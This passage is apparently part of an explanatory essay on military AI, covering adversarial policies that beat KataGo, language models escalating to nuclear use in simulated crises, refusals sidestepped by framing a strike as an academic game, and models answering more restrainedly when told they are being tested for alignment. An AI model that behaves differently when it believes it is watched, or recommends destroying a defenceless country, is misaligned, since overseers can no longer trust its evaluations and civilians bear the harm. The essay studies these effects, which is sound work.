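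The number of targets struck can rise without any progress toward the military goal, even if every strike is lawful and accurate. Suppose a country has 400 mobile launchers and needs only 40 to keep tankers out of a strait. An attacker who destroys 300 of them has hit 300 valid targets, but the remaining 100 are enough to keep the strait closed. Some of the launchers on the target list may also have already run out of missiles.

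In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) also criticises the campaign's pace. He estimates that it struck around 500 targets a day in its opening weeks, and blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo for mistaken strikes. Klare reports that American officials see the speed as an advantage because rapid, repeated attacks keep Iran from rebuilding. They could be right, but to judge that, one would have to know how fast Iran was rebuilding and how fast it would have rebuilt under a slower campaign, as well as the number of strikes.

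The software was never meant to choose the aims of a war, and former officials told Newsweek that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. This is a fair defence of the software, but it does not answer most of Feldstein's argument, which mainly criticises leaders who mistook a measure of output for a measure of success.

That mistake did not begin with AI. O'Connor likens Cooper's report to remarks by Gen. Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Iraq but did not achieve a decisive result in either. The headline's claim that AI "betrayed" the war therefore goes further than the article's evidence. AI may only have helped American forces reach the end of their target list sooner.

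The reply is less convincing about what commanders see on the screen. Maven's ranking of targets by "strategic importance" sounds like a judgment about aims. Somebody has to define that phrase in terms a program can calculate, and a commander who sees only the ranking may not know the definition. The ranking also leaves out options that are not targets, such as a ceasefire.

Measures closer to the aim would help. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. In his experience, such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures could repeat the error faster. He wants forces to examine the effects of operations that involve AI, because otherwise they can't know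 whether the tools are making things better or worse.

### Opponents who look for the weak spot

A test normally doesn't adapt to the program taking it, but an enemy will look for whatever the program gets wrong. The clearest example is from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary repeatedly played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could see how KataGo would respond to any position, but not look inside its network.

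Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick and trained another adversary.

The next adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until the adversary is about to capture the whole ring. The attack won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72 percent of games.

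The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats a program that beats the champions because it has learned to exploit one weakness in that program. Human experts then learned the trick and used it without a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, reports that the trick also works on other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. A rival could therefore practise on one program and use what it learned against another.

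*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of its practice games from hand-made positions containing such rings. The original adversary never beat the improved KataGo. But after the researchers trained that adversary a little further, it won 92 percent of games with only a slight change of strategy. Another adversary learned a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeated positions.

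For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. The final version beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker still won 81 percent of its games against it, with less than 5 percent of the training computation the defended program had used, although the attacker did less well when KataGo searched further ahead. The third defence was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, and the ring attack beat it too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself and so rarely meets such strange play.

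An enemy in war would usually have a harder time than these researchers, because it could not play thousands of practice games against a frozen copy of Maven, and Maven's developers can retrain its models when they notice a problem. But in some ways the enemy's task is easier. A Go player can make only legal moves on a small board, whereas an army can use decoys, paint, jamming and false radio traffic. ARI cites experiments in which strips of tape made an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It also warns that an enemy could tamper with training data before a system reaches the field.

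KataGo can lose to the ring, but amateur players understand it easily and can teach a beginner to defend against it. A mediocre player who knew the trick could therefore save KataGo from this defeat by stepping in only when the ring appeared. If the player also corrected KataGo's ordinary moves, KataGo would lose more games.

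## How well general-purpose models reason about war

Engineers built each planning tool in the Air Force's experiments for a single decision. Large language models, such as the one in Maven, are not specific to any task, and the best of these models can now work out the rules of games they have never seen. The old claim that machines are good only at narrow tasks is therefore no longer true in general. This doesn't establish how well the models reason about war, and most of the evidence on that comes from simulated crises.

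### Learning an unfamiliar game

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, clicks on individual cells. The player gets no instructions and has to try things, infer the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so book knowledge is little help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier.

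The score for a level is the square of the number of moves a typical successful person needed divided by the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent, so a model with a very low score may still have completed some levels. The designers say that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. That is a much weaker claim than saying an ordinary person could finish them all.

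When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. By September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that the model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The two setups differ in what the model retains between turns. On the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. On the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and software condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics but did badly at these games. With the two settings on, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.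 Some of the early failure therefore came from lost information rather than poor reasoning. An army that tests a model on its own may learn little about how it will perform inside the army's software.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The designers made the private games differ from the public ones, which makes practice on similar games less useful but doesn't rule it out. The result is strong evidence that a machine can learn a new task about as efficiently as a person.

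The games still have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the screen shows when a level is over. ARC Prize cites these limits as a reason not to call the model generally intelligent. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses people who draw sweeping conclusions about the model of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. His warning is fair when applied to war, where the opponent changes the rules and there is no clear signal that a stage has ended. The result still matters, because exploring, guessing a goal and planning are useful almost everywhere.

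Skill at new games doesn't make a model reliable about facts. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warns that language models make things up while sounding highly confident, particularly over long exchanges. A test score can hide these errors. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines the other 30, while the second answers 18 of them wrongly and declines 12. Both score 70 percent, but about one in five of the second model's answers is wrong. In an ARC game, a wrong guess uses up a move and the next screen reveals the mistake. An analyst who asks a model whether a building is still a barracks gets a fluent answer whether or not it is correct, and may not discover a mistake until after the strike.

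### Language models as leaders in a crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers studied both findings further.

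The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced its own and then chose its actual action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

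Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games, and a strategic nuclear attack was threatened in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, but a random accident escalated it to all-out war. Payne had built such accidents into the game to imitate the confusion of war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

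Much of the reasoning was good. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's actions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. Claude's actions also tended to match what it had announced while the stakes were low, then went further once nuclear weapons were involved. However, forecasts based on past behaviour failed when the behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, so Gemini forecast a conventional attack on the nineteenth, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

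GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight games that had one. Its typical peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond a threat of strategic attack. There were few games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The shift is still large enough to worry anyone who has tested a model only without time pressure.

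The rules of the game may explain some of the aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not include deaths or reward a peaceful settlement. A human who wanted to win might also have avoided concessions. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have behaved differently under the same rules.

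A small experiment by League and Dawson suggests the same. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked. They avoided war both before and after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, in which that side had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

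League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the aims and the free choice of moves. They say they can't tell which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour another explanation: models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Both explanations could be true. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the aims and the type of move separately, which would be an inexpensive way to test which difference mattered.

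Models look far less warlike in a different kind of exercise. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2, the briefings and menus of options that groups of American MBA students had used in four simulations, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models' explanations focused on stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little reasoning about how to defeat an adversary. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round.

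In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students hardly more often than chance would. This is a reason not to use these models as stand-ins for people when rehearsing a crisis. It doesn't show that the models chose wrongly, since the students were not experts and nobody knows which choices were best.

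### How much the wording matters

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a much simpler game. The model advises Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a contest with Beta, which has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and a nuclear launch guarantees it. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Each model faced three situations in four languages, 30 times each.

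The table gives the percentage of runs in which two of the models recommended a launch.

| | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, English | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, Japanese | 100 | 93 | 97 |

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet received the English prompt for the case in which Alpha is already winning. It recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons often focuses on their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese draws on that writing. This is plausible but hard to check without the training data. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect, raising the launch rate from 40 percent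 to 93 percent even though the prompt was already in English.

The two models in the table also need different warnings. An officer who consulted Claude could get opposite advice depending on the language. GPT-5.2 consistently recommended destroying a defenceless country, even when Alpha would win without doing so, which shows that consistency alone does not make a model's advice sound.

A single sentence can have a similar effect. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The scenarios combined high or low values of five factors: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged each of the 32 scenarios ten times, then did the same with the sentence "You are tested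 for alignment with human values" added at the start.

Average willingness fell from about 21 to about 7, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. Chupilkin found that the models mainly gave less weight to success and support at home. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall, so the shift is not clear evidence of greater concern for civilians.

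The result is a problem for anyone who tests models before use, because a model that detects a test may give more restrained answers than a commander will get later. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the added sentence is unusually blunt. A sensible precaution would be to repeat each test with and without such cues, in several languages, and compare the answers.

The low average of 21 also fits the pattern in the other studies, because Chupilkin's prompt gave the objective of the war but did not tell the model to win. Models escalated most in Payne's and Touchent's games, where the rules rewarded escalation, and in League and Dawson's third version, where one side had to get its way. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the aims set for the models caused the difference, but a military staff that asks a model for the best way to win should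 expect that phrasing to affect the answer.

Simulated crises can show that a behaviour is possible and which changes to the input cause it, but not how often it would happen in a real crisis. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there is no real case to check the models against. Panda and Reddie add that games between models give information about models, not about how people would act. Running more games doesn't solve this, because every copy of a model has the same biases. A thousand runs would measure one model's tendencies precisely but wouldn't show whether those tendencies are sensible.

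A model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current case. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A staff that used such a model to predict an enemy's next move might instead get a summary of what a similar enemy did in the past.

### Whether a model can judge proportionality

Software can estimate the harm an attack would do to civilians, but people disagree about whether it could also judge if that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, as the rule of proportionality requires.

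In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as states in 90 simulated crises, and Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and assigned simulated civilian casualty values to the models' choices. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 later.

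These models are old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. The two measures also have different legal meanings, which is a more lasting difficulty. A deliberate attack on a civilian object is unlawful, so counting such attacks measures compliance with the law. But 28 expected civilian deaths might be lawful in an attack on one target and clearly excessive in another. A casualty count isn't enough to determine which, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the simulations have objectively correct answers.

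Several organisations argue that the comparison requires human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns against replacing the qualitative judgments the law requires with statistical inference. It fears that civilian protection will gradually weaken as states get used to treating probabilities as legal assessments. HCSS warns that proportionality may become a calculation that leaves out ethical deliberation.

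Suppose the covered truck is a missile launcher, and four people are asleep in the sheds beside it. To weigh the launcher against the four lives, a program needs an exchange rate, and somebody has to choose it. If programmers set it in advance, they have made part of the judgment without knowing about this truck or these people. A language model doesn't need an explicit rate, but its weighing depends on training that neither the commander nor the programmer can inspect.

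On the opposite view, proportionality is a matter of performance, so if a model made better judgments than officers do, requiring an officer to decide would lead to more deaths. Drinkall's benchmark comes close to this approach because it makes parts of legal compliance measurable, though Drinkall takes no position on whether armed forces should use such systems. The case for this view rests largely on how people perform. Greipl points out in a Lieber Institute article that the legal standard is an imagined decision-maker without emotions or personal bias. Real officers are sometimes tired, frightened or angry, so comparing a real machine with an ideal human would be unfair.

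People also disagree widely about proportionality. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and others, tested how reliably people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts and officers, unlike the public, responded well to the facts that ought to matter. But the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about that result, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

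Disagreement among experts weakens the claim that human judgment is a dependable safeguard, but it also makes the performance view harder to apply, because there is no agreed answer to score a machine against. A model trained to match the average expert would reproduce a compromise that many of those experts reject.

Researchers can still test a model without an answer key. *Unreliable Protection* also checked whether people responded to relevant facts and ignored irrelevant ones, and researchers could do the same with machines. The model should become less likely to approve the strike if the number of people in the sheds rises from four to forty, and more likely if the launcher is about to fire on a city. Its answer should stay the same if the question is in Japanese instead of English.

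The models in Chupilkin's experiment would pass the first part of such a test, since their answers changed with civilian deaths and the chance of success. The effects of changing the language and adding one sentence suggest that some models would fail the last part. This is only indirect evidence, because neither experiment tested judgments of proportionality, which concerns a single attack rather than the decision to start a war. A fairer comparison would test officers and current models on the same cases with the same irrelevant changes.

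Passing would not fully answer the first side, because part of its argument is about who is responsible. The law places the duty on people, and a commander who adopts a model's verdict without understanding it has not weighed anything. The commander cannot rely on a well-phrased explanation either. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but this did not guarantee that it had given much weight to the people nearby. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states must show that their use of these tools is lawful, in a way that others can understand and verify. A strong average score would help a state make that case for the tool, but somebody would still have to explain why a particular strike was justified, such as why destroying the launcher outweighed the loss of four lives.

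## Why people follow wrong machine advice and reject right advice

Automation bias takes two forms. An *error of commission* is following a machine's wrong advice, such as accepting the label "missile launcher" on a drilling rig. An *error of omission* is failing to look further because the machine raised no alert. If software finds no match for a target on the no-strike list, a lawyer may not look for the clinic that opened last month, and that omission could kill more people than a wrong label. People also make the opposite mistake. They show *algorithm aversion* when they reject a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

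In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants showed both forms of automation bias: they missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and they acted on alerts that were wrong. But correct alerts sharply reduced the number of errors. In another experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people without an aid responded correctly to about 84 percent of events on average, and people with one to about 89 percent. The aid was right 88 percent of the time, so the people using it may have improved little on its answers.

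People seem to find it harder to notice when an AI misses a target than when it raises a false alarm. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, and one of the experiments found this difference. A false alarm gives the analyst something to examine, but a missed launcher is in a part of the image that looks ordinary.

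### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. An analyst can accept a label with one click, but has to pull up radar returns, radio traffic and older pictures to test it. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and rated how hard it was to check the machine in each task. They found automation bias even in single tasks, though many researchers had believed it arises only when people do several things at once. These were typically tasks in which people had to diagnose a problem and checking the machine's answer was difficult. The evidence is inconclusive. Few of the studies reported a statistical test against people working without the machine, and in the prescribing experiment, harder tasks did not lead to more automation bias.

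Trust also builds with use. Relying on a tool that has usually been right is sensible, but people extend that trust too far. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which users carried their trust in one AI system over to others, which people rarely do with human colleagues. An officer who has seen Maven find vehicles reliably might therefore trust its language model to write a plan, although the two programs have little in common. In another study in their review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underrated the system.

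A third explanation is that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. An analyst can blame the software for a wrong label they accepted, but not for a wrong decision to overrule it. This explanation is plausible, but reminding people of their responsibility may not help much. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI system. In the first task, participants warned about system errors clicked on one detailed view of the data about 22 times on average, compared with about 15 times for those reminded of their responsibility and about 12 for those who got neither message. A reminder in a hiring experiment is much weaker than the prospect of a military inquiry, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

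Some studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no general automation bias. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed the algorithm's advice more readily when it matched their prejudices about teachers with Moroccan-sounding names. An analyst who already expects launchers near the town may likewise accept the label because it confirms that expectation, but might examine the label "drilling rig" much more carefully.

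### Why steady accuracy can make people less careful

The classic experiment on divided attention, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), also tested the effect of reliability. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

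After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one with variable reliability. Without the competing steering and fuel tasks, participants caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found consistently in earlier research that people made more automation bias errors with steadily accurate systems than with ones that varied between high and low accuracy. A likely reason is that each run of failures reminds people to check. When a system is right hour after hour, checking never finds an error, and people with other work to do shift their attention to that work.

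People who depend on a good system are also poorly prepared for its mistakes. Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave participants an aid that worked perfectly for several trials of a control-room simulation, then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced their accuracy far more. A Maven outage could therefore do less damage than a wrong answer presented as certain, because in an outage everyone knows they have to look for themselves.

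None of this is a reason to prefer a less accurate system. Suppose a detector gives 100 labels, ten of them wrong, and an analyst catches six of the errors, so four get through. A better detector makes only two errors, and the analyst, who has stopped checking, catches neither. Fewer errors get through, but the analyst's approval is no longer a second safeguard.

### Why people reject advice that is right

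People often expect a machine to be perfect. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), this may explain why they tend to underestimate systems that are good but make mistakes. A program that mislabels one truck in twenty seems broken to people who would consider the same error rate normal in a human colleague. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can be particularly damaging to trust.

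People may not use a machine the way they talk about it. In a study in the same review, radiologists rated advice labelled as AI-generated lower than advice labelled as human, yet they relied on it. An officer who complains about Maven may still follow its advice.

A person can reason correctly and still reject right advice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an analyst is right with probability *a*, and a program is right with probability *r*. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the chance that the program is right is *r*(1 − *a*) / (*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)). If the analyst is right 90 percent of the time and the program 80 percent, that chance is about 31 percent, so the analyst should keep the original answer, even though this sometimes means rejecting right advice. If the program is instead right 95 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 68 percent,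 and the analyst should switch. Researchers therefore can't tell from outcomes alone whether a rejection shows algorithm aversion, because that depends on what the person had reason to believe about the program.

### An experiment with nine thousand adults

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan and France. Respondents used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy.

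Respondents completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. They had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation from an adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Respondents could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

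The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent for people with more, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. The index of background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge have a better sense of when to question it.

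The description of the AI also mattered, but mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average. They switched much more often if the survey described the algorithm as extensively tested.

Switching measures reliance, which is not the same as bias, since a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, is better evidence. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, that share rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This supports the idea that people who know more about AI use it more selectively. But the researchers did not assign anyone's level of knowledge, so something else about these people may explain the difference. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered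 both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The task was also hard for untrained people, who got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested, so some of the switching to wrong answers was a sensible response to what the survey had told people.

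### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a required course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

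The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate.

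The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent look low partly because the totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets had roughly 258 opportunities to make this error and the public roughly 796. Dividing by those numbers gives error rates of about 8 and 18 percent. The last row of the table comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It used only the 870 wrong-advice trials with complete data and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. Its estimates are uncertain, especially the 8.3 percent for cadets, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent. But 8.3 percent is still a more useful figure than 3.9 percent for how often a cadet follows the AI when it is wrong.

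The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. If about half the advice was right, 229 rejections would mean that the cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which seems too many. The count probably includes every case in which a cadet did not switch, even when the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The researchers do not seem to have left out these cases, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine cases would produce about 524 trials, close to the reported 516.

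Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both groups were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. That conclusion is doubtful if many of those people already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't separate people's distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

The near-identical rates may also hide a real difference between the groups. During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their practice answers, the AI would have correctly contradicted the cadets about 59 times, and they would have kept their wrong answer in about half of those cases. The public would have kept theirs about four times out of five. The paper does not report how accurate the first answers were, so this is only an illustration,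 but the cadets could have been much better at accepting corrections without the table showing it.

The cadets' greater skill may also explain some of their advantage when the advice was wrong, because a person who recognises the aircraft has a reason to ignore a wrong recommendation that a person who is guessing lacks. The gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

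Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education in AI and decision-making made the cadets more careful. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. In the regression, however, neither background in AI nor trust in it clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may already have been more careful when they arrived. To find out whether the training works, researchers would have to compare similar cadets with and without it.

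Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The young people in the public sample hardly responded to the description of testing. The cadets' response suggests good judgment, because evidence of testing, if true, is a good reason to trust an adviser. In this experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so giving weight to testing, which would usually help the cadets, gave them no benefit. An armed force that overstates how well it has tested a system could mislead its most careful officers.

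The groups also differed in ways unrelated to military education. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of everyday life. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about new technology. Their argument is reasonable for recognising aircraft, but less so for attitudes to AI advice. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets attended one American academy. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission, such as missing an aircraft in a picture that the AI had marked as empty, because respondents always saw an aircraft and had to label it.

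### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two air-defence disasters show both kinds of mistake in real operations. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are missile defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar. Both can leave identification and firing to people, recommend targets, or fire automatically unless someone intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used them.

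During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot system misclassified two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three airmen. In a third incident that year, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one. In some of the incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

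Patriot crews had several reasons to trust the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied more on drills than on judgment, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. One analysis quoted in the 2024 paper describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including problems with the displays, software and operating rules. Automation bias was therefore one cause among several. A crew with a confusing display and a few seconds to decide might have made the same mistake without trusting the machine too much.

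The Navy put more weight on human judgment. Several qualified sailors helped identify an aircraft, and could do so manually even when AEGIS was in an automatic mode. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Iran. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft. But the crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the ship shot down the airliner, killing 290 people.

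The evidence for algorithm aversion on the Vincennes is less clear than its frequent use as an example suggests. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in their West Point paper that the crew rejected the system's output. The 2024 paper, which Kahn also co-wrote, says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew read "climbing" and decided that the system must be wrong, they distrusted the machine, and more trust in AEGIS would have helped. But they may have trusted it completely, expected an attack and misread the display, in which case they needed a clearer display or someone to read the altitude again.

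In both services, people disregarded or failed to obtain information that would have saved lives. Telling crews in general to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Patriot errors more likely, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effects. The crews needed a way to tell, in the time they had, whether the system was right about each aircraft.

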